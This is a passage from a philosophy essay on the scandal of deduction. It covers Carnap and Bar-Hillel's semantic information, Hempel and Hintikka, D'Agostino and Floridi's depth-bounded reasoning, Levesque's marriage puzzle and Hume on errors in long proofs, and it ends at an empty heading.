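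Someone who has followed this proof knows that 1,001 is a product of primes even if she has never thought about 1,001. She would still have to divide to find that it is 7 × 11 × 13. General statements that people make true by decision work similarly. A librarian who rules that nobody may borrow books with red labels does not need to look at each book first.

These examples answer Sextus, because the evidence for the general statement does not include the instance. Mill's charge remains, because "any number is a product of primes" still covers 1,001. An argument can therefore avoid circularity in its evidence even though its premises cover its conclusion.

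### Contained in the premises

In a 1934 logic textbook, Morris Cohen and Ernest Nagel described a dilemma they called the *paradox of inference*, which Nuñez Hernández discusses in *Deducción y conocimiento nuevo*. An inference is invalid if its premises do not contain the conclusion, and useless if they do, because the conclusion is then not new. So no inference can be both valid and useful.

The premises of a valid argument contain its conclusion in the sense that they rule out every possibility the conclusion rules out. The conclusion can still use words that do not appear in the premises. For example, "the key is in the coat" implies "the key is in the coat or the garage is locked", although the premise does not mention the garage. If the key must be in the coat, the drawer or the car, and the garage is either locked or not, there are six combinations. The premise rules out the four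 in which the key is in the drawer or the car. The conclusion rules out only two of those four, the ones in which the garage is not locked.

The philosophers Rudolf Carnap and Yehoshua Bar-Hillel built a theory on this idea in *An Outline of a Theory of Semantic Information* (1952). They imagined a census of a village with three inhabitants that records only whether each is male or female and young or old. Each person can be one of four kinds, so there are 4³ = 64 possible results. The *semantic information* in a statement is the set of possible results that it excludes. "The first inhabitant is a young man and the second is a young woman" leaves open only four results, one for each kind of person the third inhabitant could be, and excludes the other 60.

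To measure the amount of information, they gave every possibility a positive weight, with all the weights adding up to 1. For a statement *s*, *m*(*s*) is the total weight of the possibilities in which *s* is true. They then defined two measures:

cont(*s*) = 1 − *m*(*s*)

inf(*s*) = −log₂ *m*(*s*)

Cont is the total weight of the possibilities a statement excludes. Inf is measured in bits, one for each time the statement halves the weight of what remains. If the 64 census results have equal weight, the statement about the first two inhabitants excludes 60 of them, so its cont is 60/64, or about 0.94. Its inf is 4 bits, because halving 64 four times leaves 4.

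In the argument about the key, the six combinations of place and garage already reflect the premise that the key is in one of the three places. If the combinations have equal weight, each remaining premise adds information, but the conclusion adds none.

| Statement added | Combinations left | cont of everything so far | inf of everything so far | Bits gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| If it is in the car, the garage is locked | 5 | 1/6 | 0.263 | 0.263 |
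| It is not in the drawer | 3 | 1/2 | 1 | 0.737 |
| The garage is not locked | 1 | 5/6 | 2.585 | 1.585 |
| It is in the coat | 1 | 5/6 | 2.585 | 0 |

On its own, "it is in the coat" is informative. It leaves two of the six combinations open, so its cont is 2/3 and its inf is log₂ 3, or 1.585 bits. But the premises together already have 2.585 bits, and adding the conclusion doesn't change the total.

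When a conclusion adds information, the amount depends on the weights and on how finely one divides the possibilities, as degrees of inductive support did. The conclusion of a valid argument adds zero however these are chosen, because the premises are true in exactly the possibilities where the premises and conclusion are all true, so the weight is the same. If an argument is invalid, its conclusion excludes at least one possibility that the premises left open, so it adds something. A conclusion therefore adds no semantic information if and only if the argument is valid, which makes Cohen and Nagel's dilemma a theorem about these measures.

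Carnap and Bar-Hillel also proved that the cont a conclusion adds to the premises equals the cont of the statement "if the premises are true, the conclusion is true". Suppose the searcher does not know the rule about the car. Her remaining premises leave two combinations open, the coat and the car, both with the garage unlocked. Concluding "it is in the coat" excludes the car with the garage unlocked, which adds 1/6. The statement "if it is not in the drawer and the garage is not locked, it is in the coat" is false only in that combination, so its cont is also 1/6. When an argument is valid, the corresponding "if" statement is true in every combination, so its cont is 0.

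### New to one premise or to all

A conclusion can still be new relative to some of the premises. *A Note on the Fruitfulness of Deduction* (1936) uses this to resolve the apparent paradox without denying that deduction adds nothing to the premises taken together. With *n* premises, there are 2ⁿ − 2 selections that include at least one premise but not all of them, and a conclusion may be new relative to any of these. The argument about the key has four premises and needs all of them, so its conclusion is new relative to all 14 selections.

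The note quotes an example from Cohen. A priest remarks that his first penitent was a murderer. A baron then comes in and says he was the priest's first penitent. Neither man has said that the baron is a murderer, but anyone who heard both remarks can work it out.

Statements can carry much more information together than separately. In an example from Carnap and Bar-Hillel, an object may be any of 64 equally weighted kinds. One statement limits it to kinds 1 to 32, and another limits it to kind 1 or one of kinds 34 to 64. Each leaves 32 kinds and so has an inf of 1 bit. Only kind 1 fits both, so together they have an inf of 6 bits.

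The listener, however, gets all of this information from the second statement and none from the conclusion. The note explains why a listener in the priest's company learns something when the baron speaks, but not what a listener gains by later putting together two statements they already have. Aristotle discusses such a case in the *Prior Analytics*. As Bobzien describes it, someone knows that every mule is sterile but still thinks a particular mule is pregnant, because they have not considered the two premises together.

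### Saying too much

If information is whatever a statement excludes, a contradiction strangely has more of it than any statement that could be true. "The key is in the coat and it is not in the coat" excludes all six combinations, so *m* is 0, cont has its maximum value of 1 and inf is infinite. Carnap and Bar-Hillel, who did not require information to be true, accepted this result and wrote that a self-contradictory sentence "is too informative to be true".

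The philosopher Karl Popper had met the same difficulty in 1934. D'Agostino (2013), in *Semantic Information and the Trivialization of Logic*, describes Popper's view that a scientific theory has more content the more possible observations it forbids. An inconsistent theory forbids every observation, so by this measure it would be the best theory. Popper therefore required theories to be consistent before comparing their content.

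Luciano Floridi has proposed a stricter definition, on which only true statements count as information, so contradictions contain none. D'Agostino and Floridi (2008) point out in *The Enduring Scandal of Deduction* that this leaves the puzzle about deduction unsolved. If the searcher's premises are true, they still count as information, and her conclusion still excludes nothing further. Both oddities come from equating a statement's information with what it rules out, since a contradiction rules out everything and a logical truth rules out nothing, but the stricter definition removes only the first.

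### New only to the reasoner

On Carnap and Bar-Hillel's measures, "17 × 19 = 323" has no semantic information, and a theorem of geometry adds none once one has the axioms. But they said that these statements could have a great deal of information in other senses, such as psychological information for a particular person. Their measures describe an ideal receiver who has a perfect memory, knows all of logic and mathematics, and sees every consequence of her information at once. Philosophers call this *logical omniscience*. Carnap and Bar-Hillel compared their theory to the theory of ideal gases, which is useful in physics although no real gas is ideal.

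Carl Hempel had given a similar answer in 1945. The conclusion "this figure is a triangle" repeats part of the premise "this figure is a right triangle". Hempel thought all deduction works this way, including the proof of Pythagoras' theorem from the axioms of geometry. In a passage that D'Agostino and Floridi quote, he says deduction shows people what they committed themselves to by accepting the premises, without going "one iota beyond" the information in them. A theorem can be "psychologically new", because people did not realize the axioms implied it, but it is never objectively new.

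As a logical empiricist, Hempel had a reason to insist on this. Logical empiricists held that all knowledge of the world comes from experience, and mathematics seemed to be an exception, since nobody tests a theorem by observation. D'Agostino explains that the Vienna Circle, the group in which the movement began, removed the exception by holding that logic and mathematics have no information content. On this view, a proof is certain because it adds nothing that could be false.

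The logician Jaakko Hintikka found this answer unsatisfactory. The philosopher C. D. Broad had called the unsolved problems of induction a scandal of philosophy, and Hintikka added a "scandal of deduction". Any clever first-year student, he wrote, will ask what new information deduction gives us if it is empty, since logic and mathematics would be pointless if it gave us none. He complained that Hempel had turned deduction into "some sort of intellectual psycho-analysis" that helps people see what was in front of them all along. Hintikka wanted an objective sense in which some proofs increase information, and later proposed one.

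Psychological novelty varies from person to person, so Pythagoras' theorem can be new to a pupil but not to her teacher. This idea does not as easily explain why some theorems stay unknown to everybody for centuries. A person may overlook that a right triangle is a triangle because she is tired, but mathematicians took centuries to prove Fermat's last theorem because something about it made it hard to derive from what they knew. Hempel's account treats both cases simply as failures to notice what the premises imply.

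Nuñez Hernández tries to dissolve the paradox by distinguishing implication, a relation, from inference, a process. She treats knowledge as a mental state, so a person who infers a consequence of what she already knows gains knowledge by entering a new state of this kind. In her view, the dilemma seems to have force only because Cohen and Nagel use one word for both the relation and the process.

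This shows that a conclusion can be both valid and informative, but it doesn't explain what changes when a person reaches the new state. Nuñez Hernández says the new state differs in content from the person's earlier states. But if content is a set of excluded possibilities, the searcher already had the content of "it is in the coat". Her account therefore needs a finer notion of content.

The philosopher Michael Dummett thought Hempel's view implied too much. In 1991, he warned against justifying deduction by saying that people who recognise the truth of the premises have already recognised the truth of the conclusion. If that were so, anyone who accepted the axioms of a mathematical theory would know all its theorems, and mathematics would be a matter of "getting things down on paper". Because that justification makes deduction safe but useless, Dummett wanted an account that explains both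 why deduction cannot lead from truth to falsehood and how it can extend knowledge.

The person in Aristotle's example bears out his warning, because she recognised both premises about the mule and still got the conclusion wrong.

### What Newton's theory excludes

Popper gave an example of a consequence that nobody could have been expected to recognise. Einstein's theory of gravitation contradicts Newton's, so "Einstein's theory is false" follows from Newton's theory and is part of its content on Carnap and Bar-Hillel's definition. But Newton could not have known this, because Einstein's theory did not yet exist. Popper concluded that nobody fully understands a theory, since it has infinitely many consequences that no one can foresee.

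Miller (2023), in *Logical Content and Its Malcontents*, thinks that Popper went slightly too far. Someone who had written out Newton's and Einstein's theories in enough detail in a common mathematical language could have discovered, before Einstein was born, that one implies the falsity of the other, though she might not have seen why it mattered. Miller is right that this was possible, but it doesn't make the consequence any easier to find. The person would have had to think of Einstein's theory first, and nothing in Newton's theory distinguishes it from all the other theories that contradict Newton's.

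The philosopher Danny Frederick argued from Popper's example that a valid argument need not beg the question. A theory's full content includes much that is not available to a given reasoner, and a conclusion from the unavailable part would tell her something new. Miller replies that this distinction is as trite as the one between a country and the part of it that an explorer can reach. For him, as for Popper, scientific knowledge consists of theories and everything that follows from them, whether or not anyone is aware of it, so deducing a consequence cannot add to knowledge. But this definition leaves open what a reasoner gains when she deduces a consequence that was new to her, and she certainly gains something.

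Other philosophers doubt that a statement's content includes everything that follows from it. Alberto Mura objects that, on the standard view, "Napoleon was defeated at Waterloo" shares content with a statement of Chicago's population in 1990, because both imply that at least one of them is true. Stephen Yablo likewise denies that "snow is white or expensive" is part of "snow is white".

Miller answers by rewriting the "or" statement as "if snow is not expensive, it is white". Someone who says without qualification that snow is white says so for every condition, including that snow is not expensive. Miller argues that anyone who rejects this must also deny that a general statement asserts its instances. His defence thus rests on Mill's starting claim that "all men are mortal" asserts that Socrates is mortal. If Yablo and Mura are right, the premises need not say everything that follows from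 them. But this would not help the searcher, since "it is in the coat" is hardly an irrelevant addition to what she knows.

### Not new, but useful

Cohen and Nagel moved from "not new" to "useless" as if this needed no argument. Duncombe sets the puzzle out so that the move becomes visible:

1. A valid deductive argument never has a novel conclusion.
2. An argument without a novel conclusion has no use.
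3. So valid deductive arguments have no use.

Hempel and Hintikka both reject the first statement, since they look for some sense in which the conclusion is novel. Duncombe thinks they both assume the second. He argues that Aristotle would have rejected it, although nobody posed the puzzle in Aristotle's time.

His evidence is a method in the *Prior Analytics* for finding arguments for a conclusion one already has in mind. Suppose someone wants to show that every biologist is a scholar. She lists kinds of people who are all scholars, such as geneticists, physicists and scientists. She also lists what is true of every biologist, such as being human, rational and a scientist. "Scientist" is on both lists, so it can connect "biologist" to "scholar". Every biologist is a scientist and every scientist is a scholar, so every biologist is a scholar. Since she chose the conclusion before she found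 the premises, it cannot be new to her.

Duncombe finds several uses for such arguments in Aristotle. They can make someone certain of a thing she only believed, or help her understand it by connecting it to things she knows better. A pupil who has taken it on trust that the angles of a triangle add up to two right angles can learn why they do. Such arguments are also useful in debate. In the game Aristotle describes in the *Topics*, one player defends a claim and the other asks questions to try to make him contradict it. If the claim is that knowledge and perception are the same, both players know from the start what the questioner has to prove. She needs premises her opponent will accept, for instance that people know what they remember but do not perceive it.

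The searcher could also use her argument in this way. Suppose she has already considered the conclusion, "It is in the coat", and gives it only an even chance, though she is 95 per cent sure of each of her four premises. By the theorem about uncertainties, the conclusion should then have a probability of at least 0.8, so her degrees of belief are inconsistent. Working through the argument shows her that she must raise her confidence in the conclusion or lower her confidence in at least one premise.

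Separating "new" from "useful" therefore answers the claim that valid arguments are useless, but it does less to explain how they can be useful. The biologist's friend did not learn that biologists are scholars, but she did learn that two premises on her list imply it. Duncombe considers the suggestion that the conclusion becomes novel by becoming the conclusion of a syllogism, and rejects it because the friend was treating it as a conclusion from the beginning. Even so, she did not know beforehand which premises would imply it. That these premises imply this conclusion is a logical truth, so it also has no information on Carnap and Bar-Hillel's measures. The puzzle is now about the connection between the premises and the conclusion, rather than the conclusion itself.

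Miller also accepts that valid conclusions are not new and denies that this makes deduction useless, but he rejects most of the uses that Duncombe finds in Aristotle. He argues that a deduction cannot persuade anyone who is not already persuaded of its premises, and cannot justify its conclusion unless something else has justified the premises. He attributes any persuasion or justification entirely to the premises. Miller thinks the proper use of deduction is criticism. People work out what a theory implies to look for a consequence that conflicts with the theory itself or with something else they accept. If they find one, they can reject one of the premises.

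The searcher who finds the coat's pockets empty can use her deduction in this way, and Mill's Roman uses a generalisation in a similar way when he remembers Nero. Miller adds that mathematicians also work largely by trial and error, trying a conjecture and its opposite in turn, and seldom move smoothly from axioms to theorems.

Criticism still depends on someone noticing what follows. Miller says that a successful critical argument uncovers an inconsistency that was already there. He does not count this as an advance in knowledge, because by knowledge he means the theories and their consequences. But finding the inconsistency makes a big difference to the critic. If the searcher already believes that the coat's pockets are empty, her beliefs are contradictory and have the greatest possible content on Carnap and Bar-Hillel's measures, but she may notice nothing wrong until she works through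 the argument.

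## How do earlier steps settle the next one?

The searcher finds the contradiction in her beliefs by going through the argument one step at a time. At each step she must see that something follows from what she already has and remember what she established earlier. Descartes thought deduction consisted of just this seeing and remembering.

### Links in a chain

In *Rules for the Direction of the Mind*, Descartes distinguished two ways of knowing something with certainty. In intuition, a person grasps a truth in one clear look, for example that a triangle has three sides. In deduction, she reaches a truth from others she is certain of, through an unbroken series of steps, each of which she sees clearly. He compared deduction to a long chain. Nobody can take in all the links at a glance, but someone who has gone through them in order and remembers that each is joined to the next knows that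 the last is connected to the first.

Memory is the weak point of this account, as Descartes knew. Suppose A is twice B, B is three times C, C is twice D and D is five times E. Then A is 60 times E, but someone who has learned the four relations separately won't know this unless she recalls them all. Descartes's remedy, which Gaukroger quotes in *Descartes' Conception of Inference*, was to run through such a series repeatedly until he could pass from beginning to end with almost no help from memory.

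The philosopher Ian Hacking took this to mean that deduction has no real role in knowledge, and compared Descartes to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who called proofs "gas". That seems too strong, because Descartes explains in the *Rules* that he had to add deduction to intuition since people know with certainty many things that are not self-evident.

Descartes relied on the thinker's own clear view of whether one step follows from another, while Ludwig Wittgenstein proposed a check that anyone could do on paper.

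### Reading validity off a table

Wittgenstein held in his *Tractatus Logico-Philosophicus* (1921) that if one statement follows from others, we can see this from their structure. Everyday language may hide the structure, but he writes that in an adequate notation we can recognise the formal properties of statements "by mere inspection" (English text, Wittgenstein Project website). Milkov thinks the whole book was meant to supply such a notation, not to put forward a theory.

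D'Agostino and Floridi illustrate the idea with a truth table, which has a row for every way the simple statements in an argument could be true or false. The argument is valid if its conclusion is true in every row where all its premises are true.

The argument about the key contains four simple statements: the key is in the drawer, it is in the coat, it is in the car, and the garage is locked. Each can be true or false, so the table has 2⁴ = 16 rows. (We counted only six combinations before because we assumed the key is in exactly one place.) "It is not in the drawer" leaves eight rows, and "the garage is not locked" leaves four. "If it is in the car, the garage is locked" leaves the two in which the key is not in the car. The premise that the key is in one of the three places leaves one row, in which the key is in the coat.

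A table like this makes Descartes's chain unnecessary, because nobody has to remember earlier steps. But the table doubles in length with every simple statement added, so ten statements need 1,024 rows. A computer checking a billion rows a second would take 13 days for 50 statements and about 40 trillion years for 100.

### Steps that leave no choice

The searcher doesn't need 16 rows. The unlocked garage rules out the car, and since the drawer is ruled out too, only the coat is left. Each of these is a *forced step*, meaning that what she has already established leaves only one option. If she supposed the key was in the car, she would immediately contradict one of her premises. D'Agostino and Floridi compare forced steps to the easy moves in a sudoku, where the digits already in a row, column or block allow only one digit in an empty cell.

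D'Agostino and Floridi give a longer example with seven premises: U; not-U or S; if S, then R or not-U; Q and R are not both true; if P, then Q; if not-P, then T; and if T and R, then V. Since U is true, S must be. S gives "R or not-U", and U is true, so R must be. Q and R can't both be true, so Q is false. If P were true, Q would be too, so P is false, which gives T. T and R together give V. A truth table for these seven letters has 128 rows, but they reach V in eleven small steps without having to guess.

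### Two reports about a key

Now suppose the searcher has lost her original premises and has only reports from two friends. One says the key is in the coat or the garage is locked. The other says the key is in the coat or the garage is *not* locked. If P stands for "the key is in the coat" and Q for "the garage is locked", the premises are "P or Q" and "P or not-Q".

| Key in the coat (P) | Garage locked (Q) | Premise that excludes the case |
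|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | None |
| Yes | No | None |
| No | Yes | P or not-Q |
| No | No | P or Q |

Two of the four cases remain, and the key is in the coat in both, so P follows. By Carnap and Bar-Hillel's measures, the conclusion adds nothing, just as in the original argument. But no step is forced, because an "or" statement gives the searcher something definite only if she knows that one half is false, and she does not know that about either half of either statement.

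To get further, she has to suppose something. If the garage is locked, it follows from the second friend's report that the key is in the coat. If the garage is not locked, the same conclusion follows from the first friend's report. The garage is either locked or not, so the key is in the coat. She still doesn't know whether the garage is locked, but her conclusion doesn't depend on either supposition.

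### Information held and information supposed

D'Agostino and Floridi built a theory of logical information on the difference between these two arguments. They start by changing what "or", "and", "if" and "not" mean. In a truth table, "P or Q" is true exactly when at least one of P and Q is true. This no longer holds if we replace "is true" with "someone has the information that it is true", because the searcher may know that the key is in the coat or the car without knowing which. For each statement, there are three possibilities: she has the information that it is true, she has the information that it is false, or she has neither.

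They therefore define each word by rules that use only information the reasoner already has. *Introduction* rules lead from the parts of a statement to the whole, and *elimination* rules lead from the whole to its parts.

| Statement | Introduction | Elimination |
|---|---|---|
| P or Q | True if one part is true; false if both are false | If it is true and one part is false, the other is true; if it is false, both parts are false |
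| P and Q | True if both parts are true; false if one is false | If it is true, both parts are true; if it is false and one part is true, the other is false |
| If P, then Q | True if P is false or Q is true; false if P is true and Q is false | If it is true, P gives Q and not-Q gives not-P; if it is false, P is true and Q is false |
| Not-P | True if P is false; false if P is true | If it is true, P is false; if it is false, P is true |

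The format comes from *natural deduction*, which the logician Gerhard Gentzen developed in the 1930s. To reason from "P or Q" with Gentzen's elimination rule for "or", a reasoner supposes P and derives a conclusion, then supposes Q and derives the same conclusion, and can then assert it without either supposition. D'Agostino and Floridi leave out every rule that uses temporary suppositions. They replace the "or" rule with reasoning by exclusion, which is the last step of the argument about the key.

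D'Agostino and Floridi call a temporary supposition of Gentzen's kind *virtual information*, after the virtual particles of physics, which appear and vanish. The premises do not contain this information, and the reasoner gives it up before the end. They compare its use to a proof in Euclid that moves one triangle on top of another to show that they match. If the triangles are mirror images, the reasoner has to lift one off the page and turn it over. Creatures in a flat world would have to imagine a third dimension to follow the proof, although both triangles lie in their plane.

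An argument has *depth 0* if the rules in the table are enough to reach its conclusion. D'Agostino and Floridi hold that only these arguments are truly uninformative. The argument from the friends' reports has depth 1 because it requires a supposition. At depth 2, the reasoner must make a second supposition while the first is still in force. In general, a reasoner can reach a conclusion at depth *k* if there is a simple statement such that she can reach the conclusion at depth *k* − 1 whether she supposes the statement true or false.

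An argument with four premises illustrates depth 2: "P or Q or R", "P or Q or not-R", "P or not-Q or R", and "P or not-Q or not-R". Again P follows. Supposing Q makes the first two premises useless and reduces the others to "P or R" and "P or not-R". If we also suppose R, P follows from the last premise, and if we suppose not-R, it follows from the third. Supposing not-Q works the same way with the first two premises. A proof's depth is the greatest number of suppositions in force at once, so a proof that made a hundred of them, dropping each one before making the next, would still have depth 1.

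Mathematicians often suppose instead that the conclusion is false and look for a contradiction. This works for the friends' reports, since if the key is not in the coat, the garage is both locked and not locked. D'Agostino and Floridi considered allowing one such supposition at depth 0, but two conclusions proved this way cannot always be combined, and they thought a system with that limitation was hardly a logic. For example, say someone knows that either the key is in the coat, or the garage is locked and its light is on. By supposing the opposite, she can prove that the key is in the coat or the garage is locked, and, separately, that the key is in the coat or the light is on. But if she tries to prove both at once by supposing that they are not both true, she gets stuck, because she knows that at least one is false but not which.

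D'Agostino and Floridi's rules have some odd results. At depth 0, a reasoner can't prove "the garage is locked or not locked", because without premises there is no information to apply the rules to. A reasoner also can't get from "it is in the coat or it is in the coat" to "it is in the coat", since that would require knowing that one half is false. D'Agostino and Floridi deal with such statements by shortening them or adding a special rule.

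Any conclusion can still be deduced from contradictory premises. From "the key is in the coat", one may deduce "the key is in the coat or cabbage makes people immortal". Adding "the key is not in the coat" then yields "cabbage makes people immortal". D'Agostino and Floridi call such a deduction *irregular*. They think anyone who notices that she is relying on an open contradiction should take it as a refutation of her premises, which is close to Harman's advice about inconsistent beliefs.

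### What each level costs

A reasoner can quickly find everything that follows at depth 0. Leaving aside irregular deductions, she only needs to consider statements that are parts of the premises or the conclusion, and an argument has no more parts than symbols. She can therefore list the parts, mark the premises as true, and mark other parts true or false as the rules require. Whenever she marks a part, she only has to look at the statements directly above and below it. She stops when the rules require no more marks, or when they require her to mark one part both true and false.

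D'Agostino and Floridi show that the time this takes grows at most with the square of the argument's length, *n*. For depth *k*, they give a limit proportional to *n*^(2*k*+2).

| Depth | Limit grows with | Effect of doubling the length | Value for 100 symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | *n*² | 4 times as long | 10,000 |
| 1 | *n*⁴ | 16 times as long | 100 million |
| 2 | *n*⁶ | 64 times as long | 1 trillion |
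| 3 | *n*⁸ | 256 times as long | 10,000 trillion |

These are upper limits, and many arguments take far less work. Computer scientists call a problem *tractable* if the time needed to solve it grows no faster than some fixed power of its length, so every level in the table is tractable.

Each level includes all the arguments of the level below it and some new ones, and every valid argument in propositional logic has some finite depth. An argument with ten simple statements needs at most ten nested suppositions, because once the reasoner has supposed a truth value for each statement, the introduction rules settle everything else. If she needs all ten, she is working through the truth table. Classical logic is therefore the limit of the series, but no single level includes all valid arguments, and at the limit the time bound becomes exponential, like the length of the tables.

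D'Agostino and Floridi use this against Wittgenstein. In 1971, the computer scientist Stephen Cook showed that testing whether a statement of propositional logic is always true is *NP-hard*. A fast method for this problem would provide fast methods for thousands of others that seem to have none. Computer scientists generally believe that there is no such method, a conjecture known as P ≠ NP. If they are right, people cannot always see from the structure of statements that one follows from others, because some structures are too complex to unravel in the time available. A better notation would not help, because if it made validity visible at a glance and statements could be translated into it quickly, translating and looking would be the fast method that the conjecture rules out. Truth tables do make validity visible, but they take too long to write.

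Wittgenstein could have replied that he was describing what a suitable notation would show, however long it takes to write. D'Agostino and Floridi answer by extending Hintikka's complaint that a measure of information is "well-nigh absurd" if people have no method for finding out how much information they have. Hintikka had in mind logic with "all" and "some", for which no general method exists. D'Agostino and Floridi apply his complaint to methods that exist but that nobody could ever finish carrying out.

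D'Agostino (2014), in *Analytic Inference and the Informational Meaning of the Logical Operators*, applies this to Cohen and Nagel's dilemma, which he restates as two premises: valid inferences hold purely because of what the logical words mean, and an inference that holds purely because of what words mean is trivial. The dilemma arises only if the definitions of the logical words change partway through the argument. If truth tables define the words, the first premise is true, but there is no reason to believe the second, since working out what the tables imply can be extremely hard. If the rules for information actually held define the words, the second premise is true but the first is false, because inferences at depth 1 and above need something more than the rules.

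This is a good reply to the claim that *all* valid inferences are trivial, but it is less clear that it justifies a boundary at depth 0. By D'Agostino and Floridi's own theorem, depths 1 and 5 are tractable too, so one could argue from tractability that only arguments beyond depth 5 are informative. Their reason for choosing depth 0 must be that it involves no suppositions. Whether that is a good reason depends on whether suppositions make a difference to people when they reason, which psychologists can investigate.

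### Jack, Anne and George

Jack is looking at Anne, and Anne is looking at George. Jack is married, and George is not. Is a married person looking at an unmarried person? The computer scientist Hector Levesque devised this puzzle, which usually comes with three possible answers: yes, no, and "cannot be determined".

The answer is yes. If Anne is married, she is looking at George, who is unmarried. If she is unmarried, Jack, who is married, is looking at her. Baldi and Hosni (2022), in *A Logic-Based Tractable Approximation of Probability*, use the puzzle as their example of depth 1. The puzzle doesn't state whether Anne is married, so solving it requires supposing each possibility in turn.

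The psychologist Keith Stanovich reported in Scientific American's *Rational and Irrational Thought* that more than 80 per cent of people choose "cannot be determined". Even mathematicians often get the puzzle wrong. Cresswell and Speelman (2020), in *Does mathematics training lead to better logical thinking and reasoning?*, gave it to 197 people connected with an Australian university, with no time limit.

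| Group | People | Correct | "Cannot be determined" |
|---|---|---|---|
| First year, weak school mathematics | 62 | 19% | 71% |
| First year, fair to good school mathematics | 27 | 19% | 81% |
| First year, advanced mathematics | 34 | 29% | 68% |
| Second year, advanced mathematics | 44 | 48% | 52% |
| Academics in the mathematical sciences | 30 | 53% | 47% |

About a third of them answered correctly. The differences between groups are unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.001), but the study can't show that training caused them, since people who reason well may be more likely to go on studying mathematics. More strikingly, 14 of the 30 academics gave the wrong answer, although their work involves reasoning from suppositions. Mental Floss' *This 'Marriage' Logic Puzzle Stumps Over 70 Percent of People* mentions a similar question in *The Guardian* in 2016, which 72 per cent of some 200,000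 respondents got wrong.

These results seem to support D'Agostino and Floridi, because most people fail to take a single step that is not forced. But people do not find the step hard once they think of taking it. Jack is married and George is not, so the answer is "yes" whether Anne is married or unmarried, and nobody doubts that she is one or the other. Stanovich adds that most people can work through both cases if told they need to, or if "cannot be determined" is not an option. Trouche, Sander and Mercier, in *Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups*, gave people arguments against their answers to problems of this sort, and many switched to the correct answer. Mercier's slides show the version of Levesque's puzzle that goes with the study, with Peter, Linda and Henry in place of Jack, Anne and George.

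The difficulty therefore seems to lie in noticing that a supposition would help. Nothing in the puzzle prompts one, whereas anyone who looks at the right two statements can see a forced step. The third option, "Cannot be determined", is also tempting because it correctly answers a question people are likely to ask themselves on the way, which is whether Anne is married. The figures don't show how much of the difficulty comes from the supposition and how much from this option. Separating them would require testing people on a depth-0 problem with the same options and an equally conspicuous gap in the information.

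The theorem about uncertain premises limits how unsure the searcher may be of her conclusion, even if she has never noticed that the argument is valid. Baldi and Hosni consider this too demanding for real people, so they define a series of belief measures, one for each depth, under which a reasoner only has to respect the implications within her reach. As the depth increases, the measures approach ordinary probabilities.

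### Long routines and obvious suppositions

D'Agostino suggests that depth could measure the cognitive effort an inference requires. But it is easy to find deep inferences that take little effort and shallow ones that take a lot.

If the first of a thousand statements is true and each implies the next, the last follows by 999 forced steps. The argument therefore has depth 0 and is uninformative according to the theory, as it would be with a chain of any length. This agrees with the philosopher W. V. Quine, who suggested that even an obscure logical truth depends only on the meanings of words if a chain of inferences leads to it and learning the words is enough to accept each inference. D'Agostino quotes this suggestion and notes that Quine wondered whether some logical laws might be exceptions.

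Multiplication is a more realistic case. In binary notation, we can express the rules for multiplying two numbers using only "and", "or" and "not". If the digits of both numbers are among the premises, every digit of the product follows by forced steps, because each one depends on digits already settled. The product of two 100-digit numbers is therefore depth-0 information, which anyone who knows the numbers and the rules is supposed to have already, even though it would take her many hours to work it out by hand.

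The theory captures a real difference between multiplying and factorising that Carnap and Bar-Hillel's measures miss. Someone who starts from the product and looks for the two factors soon runs out of forced steps and has to try out digits. But it is strange to say that someone who knows the factors has the product before she has done the multiplication. D'Agostino requires that people be able to tell "in practice and not only in principle" whether they have a piece of information, by which he means that they have a tractable procedure for finding out. Multiplication is such a procedure, so on this definition a person can possess information that she would need a week of routine work to discover. Dummett's objection about axioms and theorems applies on a smaller scale to the idea that whoever knows the factors knows the product.

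Some suppositions, by contrast, are obvious. Most people would see fairly quickly what follows from the two friends' reports, and no one needs to reflect to see that the garage is either locked or not locked. D'Agostino and Floridi acknowledge that some arguments beyond depth 0 are easy, but reply that tractability is a property of infinite classes of problems, so one easy example does not count against them. They are right about computation, but this reply means giving up the claim that depth measures the effort a particular argument takes.

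Depth also depends on which steps we count as basic. If we added a rule that leads directly from "P or Q" and "P or not-Q" to P, the inference from the friends' reports would have depth 0. D'Agostino and Floridi leave this rule out because it combines two compound statements. Each of their elimination rules concerns only one compound statement and its immediate parts, so a person can learn it by learning what "or" means. They concede that reasoning by exclusion can itself be explained in terms of suppositions, and that they have chosen to treat it as part of the meaning of "or".

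People also acquire new basic steps. If two cells in a row of a sudoku can each hold only a 3 or a 7, no other cell in that row can hold either. A beginner has to try a 3 and then a 7 in one of the cells and see what follows. An experienced player sees the pattern and crosses out the 3s and 7s from the rest of the row. Something similar may have happened to Descartes as he ran through his relations again and again. An argument's depth doesn't change as it becomes familiar, so depth can't explain why one person finds the argument clear and another doesn't.

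### Hume's merchants

Length also matters because people make mistakes, and a longer chain gives them more chances to do so. Hume's remark about knowledge and probability comes from a discussion of this problem in his *Treatise of Human Nature*. He wrote that the rules of arithmetic are certain but the people who apply them are fallible. Merchants, he noted, use a system of accounts that helps to expose errors, rather than relying on their own ability to add up a long column of figures.

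Hume then shortened the column one figure at a time until only two single numbers were left to add. He found no point at which probability turned into knowledge, and he thought one could not gradually become the other. Since the long sum was clearly only probable, he concluded that the shortest sum was only probable too.

A numerical example illustrates the shading that Hume ruled out. Suppose a person has a 0.999 probability of carrying out each step correctly, and her mistakes are independent. Her probability of making no mistakes is about 0.90 over 100 steps, 0.37 over 1,000, and 1 in 22,000 over 10,000. Even if her premises are certain and every step of the deduction she intended is forced, there is still doubt about whether she carried it out correctly.

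Hume also observed that a mathematician becomes more confident each time he goes over a proof, and more confident still when his friends approve of it. This is reasonable. Suppose two people independently work through the 1,000 steps and get the same result. The probability that both made no mistake is 0.37², or about 0.137. The probability that both went wrong is 0.63², or about 0.40, but two people who go wrong will seldom arrive at the same wrong answer. If they do so one time in a hundred, the probability that they agree on a wrong answer is about 0.004. Given that they agree, the chance that they are right is 0.137/0.141, or about 97 per cent. It helps less for one person to repeat the calculation, because someone who misreads a 7 as a 1 may do it again.

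He went on to argue that we should also doubt our estimate of our own reliability, then doubt that second judgment, and so on, until no belief is left. He thought only human nature prevents this. The conclusion follows only if each new doubt lowers the probability. But an estimate of 0.37 may as easily be too low as too high, so being unsure of it is no reason to keep lowering it.

### Proofs that nobody can survey

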